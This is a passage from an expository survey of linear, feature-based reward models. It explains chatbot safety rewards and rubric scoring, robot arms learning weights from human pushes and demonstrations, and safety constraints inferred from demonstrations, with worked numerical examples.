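1. Write a policy that divides requests into those the chatbot should fulfil, those it should refuse briefly (such as a request for malware) and those it should decline with sympathy (such as a request for methods of self-harm).
2. Break the policy down into yes-or-no propositions about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental".
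3. Ask a language model, the grader, whether each proposition is true, and use the probability it gives to "yes" as a feature.
4. Define five classes of answer, from "ideal" to "contains disallowed content", and use the probability of each class as a further feature.
5. Generate four answers of different quality to each of about 6,700 requests, for example one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the disallowed content.
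6. Adjust the weights until the total reward ranks the answers as the policy requires.

The model had 20 features for brief refusals, 23 for sympathetic ones and 18 for requests that the chatbot should fulfil. For every pair in which answer a should rank above answer b, the fitting procedure minimises

penalty = max(0, 1 + reward of b − reward of a)

If a perfect refusal scores 2.0 and a judgmental one scores 1.6, the penalty is 0.6. The penalty is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher.

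The safety score is linear in the class features but not in the propositions, because the researchers multiplied the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescaled the results, so the features already contain interactions. Suppose an ideal refusal has to refuse, apologise and avoid being judgmental. If an answer has probabilities of 0.95 for refusing, 0.9 for apologising and 0.9 for being judgmental, its probability of not being judgmental is 0.1, and the product before rescaling is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.09. The product is low even though the answer very probably refuses and apologises.

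Researchers who knew the policy well then judged answers from three chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. The F1 score in the last column is an average of the other two scores that is low if either is low.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
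| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The lead over the chatbot trained on human safety ratings is clear, but the 1.3-point lead over the helpfulness-only chatbot may be due to chance, since the standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8.

These results provide little evidence about how people judge safety when they haven't been given rules. The target rankings came from applying the policy's rules to the same propositions that supplied the features, so a good fit mainly shows that a weighted sum can express the policy. Where human raters' preferences differed from what OpenAI wanted, the researchers treated the difference as an error in the data. For example, some raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help people elsewhere.

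Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for the "ideal" class down to −1 for disallowed content. In a smaller chatbot, these weights gave an F1 of 93.1, and multiplying them by ten gave 92.9, compared with 94.1 for fitted weights. Rough weights did nearly as well, as Dawes found for expert judgments. But the overall size of the weights affected the style of refusals, because the safety score is weighed against the helpfulness score. With the original hand-set weights, 2.9% of brief refusals had the ideal style, compared with 67.5% when the weights were ten times larger and 76.7% with fitted weights.

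### Adding up harms and benefits

SafetyAnalyst, a system that researchers first released in 2024, rates requests instead of answers. It estimates how harmful it would be for a chatbot to comply. As Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAFETYANALYST*, a language model first lists everyone whom the answer might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. It labels every effect with a likelihood (low, medium or high), an extent (from minor to major) and whether it would be immediate. A separate formula then computes

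harmfulness = sum over all effects of (action × likelihood × extent × immediacy)

where each word stands for a weight and benefits count as negative. The formula has 28 weights, which anyone can inspect or change. The researchers fitted them to 500 requests, half labelled harmful and half benign.

The score is a sum over effects, and the properties of each effect are multiplied together, much as probability and severity are in the driving risk field. The fitted weights were simpler than the formula allows. Unlikely effects and minor harms counted for almost nothing, all larger harms counted equally, and a benefit counted 7.6% as much as a harm. The score is therefore close to a count of likely harms above the minor level, weighted by the kind of action.

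Shuffling the labels supports this reading. On one benchmark, shuffling the likelihoods lowered F1 from 90.9 to 82.0, while shuffling the extents lowered it only to 90.7. The number of harms on the list may also account for much of the performance. Multiplying the average numbers of people, actions and effects gives roughly 210 harmful effects for a harmful request and 90 for a benign one. The language model determines the length of that list before any weights are applied.

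Across six benchmarks, SafetyAnalyst had an average F1 of 81.2. WildGuard, the best of the specialised black-box classifiers, scored 71.7, and GPT-4 scored 81.6 when asked directly. WildGuard did better than SafetyAnalyst on four of the six benchmarks. But the average weights every request equally, and more than half of the requests came from one benchmark, where SafetyAnalyst led WildGuard by 75.4 to 58.2. If each benchmark counted equally, WildGuard would average 87.0 and SafetyAnalyst 86.6. The readable formula therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all. Li and colleagues caution, however, that adding up harms and benefits will not be enough for safe decisions.

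The individual harms and benefits were less convincing. The researchers asked 126 online workers whether the listed people, effects and labels were plausible. Forty of them checked SafetyAnalyst's own lists, and the rest checked lists from the larger models that had supplied its training data. Workers rated the affected people in SafetyAnalyst's lists as plausible 76.5% of the time, but the harmful effects only 54.4% of the time and the beneficial ones 56.1%. Li and colleagues describe the overall results as broad agreement. A score can separate harmful requests from benign ones even if many of the listed effects are doubtful, as long as the model lists more of them for harmful requests, but the list would then explain poorly why a particular request is harmful.

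### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI later changed the way it combined helpfulness with safety. For GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, used

reward = helpfulness × safety

where two models each score the answer from 0 to 1. An answer that gives full instructions for a bomb might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. An equally weighted average would give it 0.5, the same as a safe but useless answer. The product gives both of them 0. Greater helpfulness also raises the product in proportion to safety, so the two features interact. A refusal can still earn a reward, because the helpfulness score includes indirect help such as a safer alternative.

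Yuan and colleagues compared this training with training that rewarded correct refusals, using about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. The new method made answers more helpful, and it made them safer when a request had both legitimate and harmful uses, as many questions about biology or computer security do. The researchers changed the example answers as well as the reward, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying. The safety score again measured compliance with a written policy.

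### Criteria written for each request

Many other newer systems use a rubric, a list of criteria that experts or a language model write for a particular request. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a language model judges the answer on each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted sum of the results. In implicit aggregation, the model receives the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses implicit aggregation with two judge models, which each rate an answer from 1 to 5, and a formula that gives more weight to the more confident judge. Implicit aggregation doesn't specify how a judge combines the criteria, so the score could be any function of them, linear or not.

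Systems that add up the criteria typically weight them equally, according to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026). Equal weights can reward a wrong answer, as Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *Not All Criteria Matter*. In their example, a user asks for the capital of France, and a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than the correct answer because two minor criteria together count for more than the essential one.

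One solution is to ask a language model which of each pair of criteria matters more for the request, and to compute weights whose ratios match the replies as closely as possible. Suppose correctness matters three times as much as either the heading or the closing, which matter equally. The weights are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so a correct answer with neither a heading nor a closing beats an incorrect answer with both, by 0.6 to 0.4. On six benchmarks, weights computed this way agreed with recorded preferences between answers better than equal weights did. The benchmarks covered the general quality of answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety.

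Within a single request, the score is a weighted sum of criteria with the same weights for every answer, but both the criteria and the weights change from one request to the next. Using a new model for each request accounts for context, but it is a much weaker form of linearity than applying one set of weights to a few fixed features. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that the relevant features and their weights also depend on the two answers being compared. With that much freedom, a good fit would not be evidence that people judge answers by adding up weighted features.

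Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that criteria don't have equal influence even when they are weighted equally. Their judge gives a high score when it is confident that an answer meets a criterion and a low score when it is confident that the answer doesn't. On one dataset, the gap between these scores averaged 22 across criteria, with a standard deviation of about 9. If the gap is 30 for one criterion and 10 for another, meeting the first adds three times as much to the total.

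Rescaling the scores to make the gaps equal reduced the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion. Fan and colleagues did better by capping how far any criterion could separate two answers. This turns the weighted sum into an additive model in which each curve is flat at both ends. The correct ranking in their tests was based on the number of criteria each answer met, so their experiments test how to recover a sum from noisy scores and not whether people's preferences are a sum.

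### Predicting people's own choices

Movva and colleagues provide a more direct test, using seven datasets in which people or other judges chose between two answers. They removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems, and then took four steps:

1. Convert each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other.
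2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each difference with a few active features from a larger set. They used 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair.
3. Ask a language model to describe each feature in words, such as "uses emojis".
4. Predict the choices from the features with the logistic rule, as in studies of robot trajectories.

On average, the weighted sum had an AUC of 0.672, where guessing gives 0.5. An unrestricted reward model given the full text reached 0.766. Movva and colleagues report that the weighted sum achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. A similar calculation based on accuracy gives 96% for the linear model of crash dilemmas, but that model received the same information as the network it was compared with, whereas the reward model here also had access to everything that the 32 features left out.

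Part of the shortfall comes from reducing the text to 32 features. The features gave 84% of the improvement that the full lists of numbers gave, which implies an AUC of about 0.70 for those lists. By this rough estimate, the reduction accounts for about a third of the gap between 0.672 and 0.766. The rest could come from information missing from the lists, or from curves and interactions.

A few features seem to capture most of what a weighted sum can predict. In an earlier version of the study, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal in six datasets. Other reward models add hand-picked features to a numerical representation of the text. For example, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds an answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the request and whether it is a refusal.

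Describing how answers differ takes far more dimensions than this. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (*From Weights to Words*, 2026) had a language model propose 15 named dimensions for chatbot answers. These captured about 6% of the variation in the answers' numerical representations, compared with 14% to 17% for 10 to 15 dimensions of moral dilemmas, films and wines. The best possible 15 dimensions, which have no names, would capture about 43%. But answers can differ in many ways that nobody cares about, so the 6% is not a limit on how well named features predict preferences. In experiments with about 450 people each, the named dimensions improved predictions of choices about dilemmas and films, but the researchers did not run such an experiment on chatbot answers.

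A feature's weight can also depend on which requests the dataset contains. In one dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of these requests. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model that learned a fixed negative weight would wrongly penalise the same content in answers to questions about sustainability.

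### What a linear last step leaves out

Most reward models are linear in their last step. A large network turns the request and the answer into a list of numbers, and a final layer computes a weighted sum of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe this linearity as the usual assumption when developers train language models on human preferences. The assumption is easy to satisfy because training can change the network until a weighted sum of its outputs fits people's choices.

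Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made that last step interpretable. They took the first half of a language model, added a sparse autoencoder and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. For example, one feature that responds to ethical considerations has a positive weight, and one that responds to harmful advice has a negative weight. The table compares their model, SARM, with other reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferences between answers.

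| Reward model | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| SARM | 73.6 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.3 | 87.3 |
| Skywork (conventional) | 71.8 | 94.2 |
| ArmoRM (weighted sum of named attributes) | 66.5 | 82.2 |

SARM had the highest overall score, though Skywork did better on safety. A weighted sum can therefore match unrestricted models if its features are good enough. But SARM is very different from a low-dimensional model with features chosen in advance. It has about 65,000 features, with 192 active for any answer, and training adjusted both the weights and the layers beneath the features.

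The readable last step still helps control the reward. Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature, which raised the scores of safe answers to safety-related requests and left other scores almost unchanged. *SAFER* (2025) similarly looks for safety features inside an existing reward model, and *SparseRM* (2025) trains a small linear layer on preference-related features when little human data is available.

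Named features depend on large networks too. OpenAI's researchers tested graders of four sizes against labels the researchers had assigned themselves. The smallest grader got 44% of the propositions right, and the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, got 94%. Deciding whether a refusal is judgmental evidently takes much more computation than adding up the results. The weights can show that "judgmental" lowered a chatbot's reward, but not why the grader considered the answer judgmental.

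Errors in these judgments directly affect the sum. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), language model judges agreed with the majority of human experts 78% to 84% of the time on whether an answer addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on whether its execution was clear. Adjusting the weight on clarity can reduce the effect of inaccurate clarity judgments on the sum but can't correct them.

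### Disagreement about refusals

Raters differ in how they weigh refusals, so no single weight can fit them all. On LMArena, a public website where people compare chatbots, Movva and colleagues found that a refusal lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered that chance by 14 points. Needless refusals don't explain the LMArena result, because the strongest examples were proper refusals of toxic requests. But the two datasets contain different requests and answers, so differences in values may not explain all of the contrast.

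A reward model trained on the LMArena choices picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of the safety tests in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. Movva and colleagues then reversed the choices in 1,000 pairs where people had most clearly rejected a refusal, which raised accuracy on the safety tests to 46.2% without lowering it on other tests. As with OpenAI's rules, the improvement came from replacing what people chose with what the developers considered safe.

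People within one dataset also disagree. Movva and colleagues fitted separate weights to annotators who had rated many conversations, and found that they differed by far the most on whether they preferred bullet points or paragraphs. Most preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, which gives their weight the opposite sign. Using personal weights for this one feature raised AUC by up to 1.1% after 16 conversations per person. Some preferences also varied with country, gender and politics.

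These group differences are not specific to safety. Knowing that someone prefers paragraphs is little help in predicting whether they would accept instructions for making a weapon. Li and colleagues suggest fitting models to particular groups using DICES, a dataset designed to capture how people's safety ratings of conversations with AI vary. They propose refitting SafetyAnalyst's 28 weights to each community's labels, but have not yet tested this on different populations. New weights would help if communities disagree about how much each harm matters, but not if people disagree about whether the harm would occur at all, as SafetyAnalyst's annotators often did.

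A detailed policy reduces such disagreement but doesn't remove it. OpenAI's annotators had spent months labelling similar requests under similar instructions, yet they agreed with only 85% of the automatic labels that marked a request as one the chatbot should fulfil. They agreed with 90% of the labels for brief refusals and 96% of those for sympathetic refusals. In the other cases, the annotators and the automatic system differed over which kind of answer was appropriate, and therefore over which set of features and weights should apply.

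## Teaching a robot arm when a feature is missing

In the lane-change study, adding a courtesy feature changed the weights on speed and jerk about a hundredfold, which suggests that a missing feature can badly distort the other weights. This distortion matters more when a robot learns from its user while it works, because the robot acts on the new weights immediately. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied the problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, using a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a cup. People guided the arm through the task or pushed it while it moved. The robot's cost function had only a few features and sometimes lacked the one people cared about.

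### What a push changes

The robot plans the movement with the lowest cost w·Φ, where Φ lists the features added up along the whole movement. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends the rest of its plan in the direction of the push and compares the feature totals before and after. The standard rule then changes the weights in proportion to the difference:

new w = old w − α·(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

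where α sets how fast the robot learns. If a push lowers a feature's total, the weight on that feature rises, and the robot tries harder to keep the total low in future.

The rule is a compromise between making the pushed movement cheap and keeping the weights close to their old values. The new weights minimise

w·(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned) + |w − old w|² / 2α

and setting the derivative to zero gives the rule above.

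This calculation assumes that the person was trying to change the features in the list. Suppose the only feature is height above the table, added up over every point of the movement, and α is 0.1. A person twists the robot's hand to level a tilted cup and accidentally lowers it, which reduces the height total by 2 m. The weight on height rises by 0.2, so the robot now moves closer to the table. The cup is still tilted, and the person may have to push the arm back up. The weight would stay the same only if the push left the height total unchanged, which is unlikely when someone grabs a moving arm. In one of the researchers' examples, pushes meant to keep the cup upright changed the weight on table distance and made the arm's path oscillate.

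### Estimating whether any weights fit

Bobu and colleagues' remedy was to estimate a second quantity, β, along with the weights. They added it to the maximum-entropy rule from the driving studies, with a minus sign because w·Φ is now a cost:

P = exp(−β·w·Φ) / (sum of exp(−β·w·Φ) over all possible movements)

At β = 0 every movement is equally likely, so a person's choice gives no information about the weights. At a high β the person nearly always chooses the movement with the best score under the weights. Earlier methods fixed β in advance. If the robot estimates it instead, β measures how well the known features can explain what the person did. The estimate is high when some set of weights gives the demonstration close to the best score, and near zero when every set gives it a poor score. The overall size of the weights must be fixed, because doubling them has the same effect as doubling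 β.

For demonstrations, the robot compared 19 sets of weights, each with nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. This method is too slow for responding to a push, so the researchers used a shortcut for corrections. The robot finds the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and computes

β = k / (2λ·(|u|² − |u*|²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the weakest sufficient one, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is a constant for how much people dislike effort. Take a push with a strength of 10. If a push of 9.9 would have changed the known features just as much, the difference in squares is about 2. If a push of 2 would have been enough, the difference is 96 and β is about 48 times lower. Someone levelling a cup puts most of their effort into a twist that barely affects height, so β is low.

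The robot then converts β into p, the probability that its features explain the push, and scales the update by it:

new w = old w − α·p·(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

with p = G1 / (G1 + G0). G1 is the probability, given β, that the push is explainable, multiplied by how likely the new feature totals would then be. G0 is the same product for a push that the features can't explain. When p is 1, this is the standard rule, and when p is 0, the weights don't change. If p were 0.1 in the cup example, the weight on height would rise by only 0.02. Since people often disturb several features by accident, the robot estimates β separately for each feature.

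### Four cases with 12 demonstrators

Twelve people guided the arm from a high shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The cost function had three features: speed, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. In each of four cases, the researchers told participants what to prioritise.

When demonstrators were told to avoid the laptop, the model included the relevant feature, and 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. The other two passed too close to the laptop. Combining all 12 still produced the correct weights, but the most likely β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration.

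Participants also demonstrated keeping the cup away from their own body, but the robot had no feature for this. Confidence was low for every set of weights and fell further when the researchers combined the demonstrations, as it should when a feature is missing.

The researchers then repeated the instruction with the person starting in a different position. This time, some of the paths that avoided the body also kept the cup well away from the laptop. The robot inferred from one such path, with high confidence, that the person cared only about the laptop. Other participants took a short path that ignored the laptop, and these demonstrations left the robot with low confidence. Its confidence was fairly low when it used all 12 demonstrations together, though avoiding the laptop was still the leading explanation.

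The method therefore fails to detect a missing feature when a known one happens to vary with it. The mistake may go unnoticed while the person and the laptop stay where they are. If someone moves the laptop, the robot could carry hot coffee close to the person while avoiding the laptop.

In the remaining case, the robot had the relevant feature, but in a form that didn't match people's behaviour. The robot added up distance from the table along the whole movement, so the path with the lowest total dropped to the table immediately and skimmed along it. Most people instead lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration fitted several sets of weights, and the right set was clear only when all 12 demonstrations were combined. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people choose movements.

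### Corrections with and without the right feature

Another 12 people pushed the arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The robot didn't learn during these trials, so the researchers could analyse the same pushes with different lists of features. β was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017). When the list lacked it, β was usually close to zero, but the pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so the standard rule would have learned something false from them.

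The researchers used these data to calibrate the corrected rule, then compared it with the standard one in a user study with 12 participants. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in two others. The robot's cost function included the feature that needed correcting in only one task of each pair. Every participant tried both rules on all four tasks, after seeing the movement they were supposed to teach.

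| Measure | Relevant feature present | Relevant feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the desired and actual feature totals | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with the corrected rule (p = 0.001) |
| Total change in the weights during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Lower with the corrected rule (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the corrected rule, and less need to undo their own corrections. But they didn't rate the robot significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, since ignoring a push can keep the robot from learning the wrong thing but can't teach it to hold a cup upright if it has no feature for the cup's angle.

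### Teaching the feature itself

A robot with low confidence can also ask for help. In Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing structure in reward learning by learning features*, a β below a set threshold prompts the robot to ask the person to teach it a new feature. The person does this with feature traces, which are short movements from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person holds the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The robot then does the following:

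1. Pair up the states in each trace. The earlier state in a pair should have the higher feature value, so a trace of 31 states provides 465 comparisons.
2. Train a small neural network on these comparisons with the logistic rule, using the difference between the two feature values as the difference in score.
3. Train the same network to give all the starting states equal values, and all the end states equal values.
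4. Add the network's output to the list of features, and use the original push to set its weight.

The reward is still a weighted sum, but the new feature can include any curve or interaction the network can learn. While teaching a feature, people don't have to put numbers on their preferences or weigh one concern against another. Bobu and colleagues expected that sharp limits would be cumbersome to teach this way and that abstract qualities such as comfort would be difficult.

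An expert needed about four traces to teach table distance or laptop distance well, but more for a feature that penalised passing between two objects. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. The features they taught were much closer to the correct ones than untrained networks were, and not significantly worse than features taught by experts.

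The researchers compared this method with a reward that a neural network learned entirely from demonstrations. The network received the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects, plus any features the robot already had. When one feature was missing, the weighted sum with the taught feature was closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested. This was still true when novices taught the feature in a simulator and experts provided the network's demonstrations on the real arm.

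The advantage was smaller when the robot started with no features. The network eventually learned a reward based only on table distance, but did worse than the taught features when the reward combined two or three features. When novices taught the features, the two approaches did not differ reliably, probably because errors in several features added up.

The researchers also tried a weighted sum of random features, produced by untrained networks, and found it consistently worse than the fully learned reward. So a linear reward could be better or worse than a flexible one, depending on its features. However, the researchers defined the true rewards as weighted sums of the features being taught, which favoured their method, and they did not test people's own preferences.

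Correlations also made it surprisingly hard to train the robot to learn individual features from both positions and orientations, which varied together in the data. The researchers therefore reported results from networks that received only one or the other.

### Later methods

More recently, researchers have looked for feedback that shows more directly which feature a person means. Pulling an arm away from a laptop may also lengthen its path, change its posture and move it away from the edge of the table, so the correction may not show which change the person wanted. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot repeats the same movement and the person moves the objects around it. If moving the laptop makes the movement acceptable, features of the movement itself, such as path length or posture, can't explain the change.

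In one test, a harmless cup stood next to the laptop. All the models trained on traces of the robot's movement learned to avoid the area around both objects, though only the laptop mattered. When trained on traces in which the laptop moved and the cup didn't, a model that described each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned roughly the right feature. Two other models learned to avoid too wide an area, and the 2022 method failed to connect the feature with the laptop. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, so it is unknown how well ordinary users would make them.

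A robot can also have a feature in its list but give it the wrong weight because the demonstrations provide little information about it. Merker and colleagues look for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. The robot then names the uncertain feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

In a study with 12 people and a real arm, the reward rose by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when people first watched the robot's current behaviour. Much of the gain came from the analysis, which gave the named feature more influence in the new demonstrations. Without that adjustment, the reward fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. With the adjustment in all three conditions, the results did not differ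 significantly. The method chooses from a fixed list of features, so it can't discover one that isn't on the list.

Language can also help identify the feature. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of 19 measurements of the scene are relevant. Training then penalises any change in the reward when only an irrelevant measurement changes. If the instruction is just "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person was avoiding. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that combined language with demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

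*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) keeps the weighted sum and uses a language model to edit its features. If a user complains about coffee near a laptop, for example, the system (FLEX) can add a feature for the laptop, broaden it to all electronics and remove an irrelevant feature for a bowl. The table gives the reward each method achieved in simulated navigation, where 0 is the worst possible path and 1 is the best.

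| Problem with the feature list | Method that only adds | Method that only removes | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature was missing | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| A feature was irrelevant | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.59 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Both, and a feature was too narrow | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

In another experiment, a simulated arm received sequences of five corrections. FLEX still did well, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they picked up irrelevant features. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, so it works for widely shared preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, but fails for personal or surprising ones.

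Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, drop the assumption that a correction shows ideal behaviour. Using 876 corrections from 120 people, they trained neural networks to score the corrected movement above the one it replaced. They trained other networks on the moments before each correction, when the robot's behaviour was presumably getting worse. Combining the two sources worked well for inferring a person's goal and for predicting corrections, including for people whose data was not used in training. These networks can represent curved relationships and interactions between inputs, but they can't respond to something that none of their inputs measure.

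### Why more features can hide mistakes

Adding features lets a robot consider more explanations for a person's behaviour, but it can also make a missing feature harder to detect. If the robot in the body-avoidance case had also measured distance to the person, it could have considered the correct explanation. But Bobu and colleagues point out in their 2020 study that the more a cost function can express, the more likely it is that some set of weights will fit any given input. The robot may then treat the effect of a missing feature as slight noise in the person's behaviour and remain highly confident.

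Suppose a demonstration about a missing feature has a 20% chance of looking like an attempt to control any particular known feature, independently of the others. With one known feature, the robot is misled 20% of the time. With three, the chance that at least one fits the demonstration is 49%. With ten, it is 89%, so a single demonstration would rarely produce a warning.

More demonstrations help if they differ enough. If the chances were also independent across five demonstrations, any particular wrong feature would fit all five only 0.03% of the time, and at least one of ten wrong features would do so about 0.3% of the time. To get close to that independence, people would have to change where they and the objects are between demonstrations. If the laptop and the person stay put, the same wrong feature may fit every time, and each new demonstration would then increase the robot's confidence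 in it.

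## Safety limits learned from demonstrations and corrections

Robots can also learn from people what they must never do. Like an objective, a learned constraint of the form w·φ ≤ limit depends on a list of features. An error in the limit wrongly permits or forbids whole behaviours, whereas an error in a weight shifts a trade-off, so a robot that gives too little weight to distance from people still gives up some speed to keep farther away. Because going faster usually finishes the task sooner, a robot tends to use everything a limit allows, and its behaviour directly reflects any error in the limit. Limits still suit some requirements better than weights do. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that a rule against hitting pedestrians is more natural as a hard limit than as a penalty.

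### One missing feature, two opposite errors

Take a robot that moves among people, and suppose the true rule is

speed ≤ 0.5 × distance to the nearest person

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. People demonstrate the task in a hall, where everyone is 4 m away, and drive the robot at up to 2 m/s. If speed is the robot's only feature, it learns "speed ≤ 2". In a room where people are 2 m away, it then drives at 2 m/s, twice the safe speed.

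A robot that learns from demonstrations in a corridor with 1 m of room makes the opposite error. It learns "speed ≤ 0.5" and moves through the hall at a quarter of the speed people would accept.

Pooling the corridor and hall demonstrations doesn't produce a speed limit that suits both, because any limit between 0.5 and 2 is too high for the corridor and too low for the hall. A linear model can fit both if distance is added as a feature, because the constraint speed − 0.5 × distance ≤ 0 is linear in speed and distance.

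### Inferring limits from what people avoid

Inverse constraint learning searches for limits that explain a person's behaviour. The 2019 method assumes that the robot already knows the person's goal. If the person didn't take a shortcut that would have served that goal better, a limit probably forbids it.

The calculation uses the maximum-entropy rule from the driving studies, but leaves forbidden movements out of the sum over candidates. For example, if three routes have exp(reward) values of 6, 2 and 2, the probability of choosing the second is 0.2. If the first route is forbidden, that probability rises to 0.5. The algorithm looks for the restrictions that make the demonstrations most likely. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this version needed known dynamics and a limited set of discrete states, and extends the approach to remove both requirements.

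Real drivers have goals that an observer rarely knows. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* presents a method, CoCoRL, that needs to know only that the demonstrations were safe:

1. Add up the features along each demonstration to get its totals, Φ, averaging over repeated runs and counting later moments slightly less.
2. Collect every weighted average of these totals. With two features, this set (the convex hull) is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.
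3. For a new task, choose the best behaviour whose totals lie inside the set.

If two demonstrations satisfy a limit w·Φ ≤ L, then so does any mixture with a share λ of the first:

w·(λΦ1 + (1 − λ)Φ2) = λ(w·Φ1) + (1 − λ)(w·Φ2) ≤ L

This holds for every linear limit, so the robot doesn't need to know the weights or how many limits there are. The set can't be made larger without losing the guarantee, because each behaviour outside it would violate some limit that is consistent with the demonstrations.

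In the speed example, suppose one demonstration is at 2 m/s with 4 m of room and another is at 0.5 m/s with 1 m. If the robot has both features, the line between these points includes 1 m/s with 2 m of room, which is the fastest safe speed at that distance. But standing still with 2 m of room is not on the line, so the robot would need demonstrations of slower driving to count that as safe. If speed is the only feature, the set contains every speed from 0.5 to 2 m/s, and the robot again drives too fast in the room.

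### When the average of two safe paths is unsafe

CoCoRL's guarantee holds only if the safety limits are linear in the features. Suppose the only feature is a robot's sideways position x, and a person is standing at x = 0. One safe demonstration passes 1 m to the person's left (x = −1) and another passes 1 m to the right (x = 1). Their average is x = 0, a path through the person. The guarantee doesn't apply here because the true rule, |x| ≥ 1, is not linear in x.

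In this example, a person stands at x = 0 and the two demonstrations pass at x = −1 and x = 1. A robot that tosses a coin to choose a side is safe, and its average position is 0. A robot that drives straight through the person has the same average, so CoCoRL can't distinguish the two when x is the feature. With |x| as the feature, both demonstrations have a value of 1 and the path through the person has a value of 0, so CoCoRL rules out that path.

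CoCoRL also limits totals over a whole run, so a run can stay within the limit and still include dangerous moments. For example, a robot could spend half its run at 1 m/s with 4 m of room and the other half at 1.5 m/s with 1 m of room. Its average value of speed − 0.5 × distance is 0, which is within the limit, but it drives at three times the safe speed for half the run. A feature that counts unsafe moments would prevent this, but the designer would already have to know the safety rule to write one.

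A reward can't reliably replace a safety limit. Suppose a delivery robot may use a quiet corridor on at most half its trips. If the reward is higher for the corridor than for the other route, the robot always uses the corridor, and if the reward is lower, it never does. If the rewards are equal, any share of trips through the corridor is equally good, including all of them. The CoCoRL paper proves that inverse reinforcement learning can fail in this way, because the best behaviour under a limit may require a mix of actions that no reward makes uniquely best.

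CoCoRL was tested in grid worlds and at a simulated road intersection, where it needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. After learning only from left and right turns, it drove straight across safely. Limits learned among defensive drivers also kept it safe among aggressive ones. When the software found no solution inside the safe set, the car waited in front of the intersection. Methods based on inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits or safe distances.

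The researchers generated all the demonstrations by computer and defined the limits at the intersection as linear in the features. The results therefore support the mathematics but can't show whether people's own limits are linear.

### Corrections that cut away possible limits

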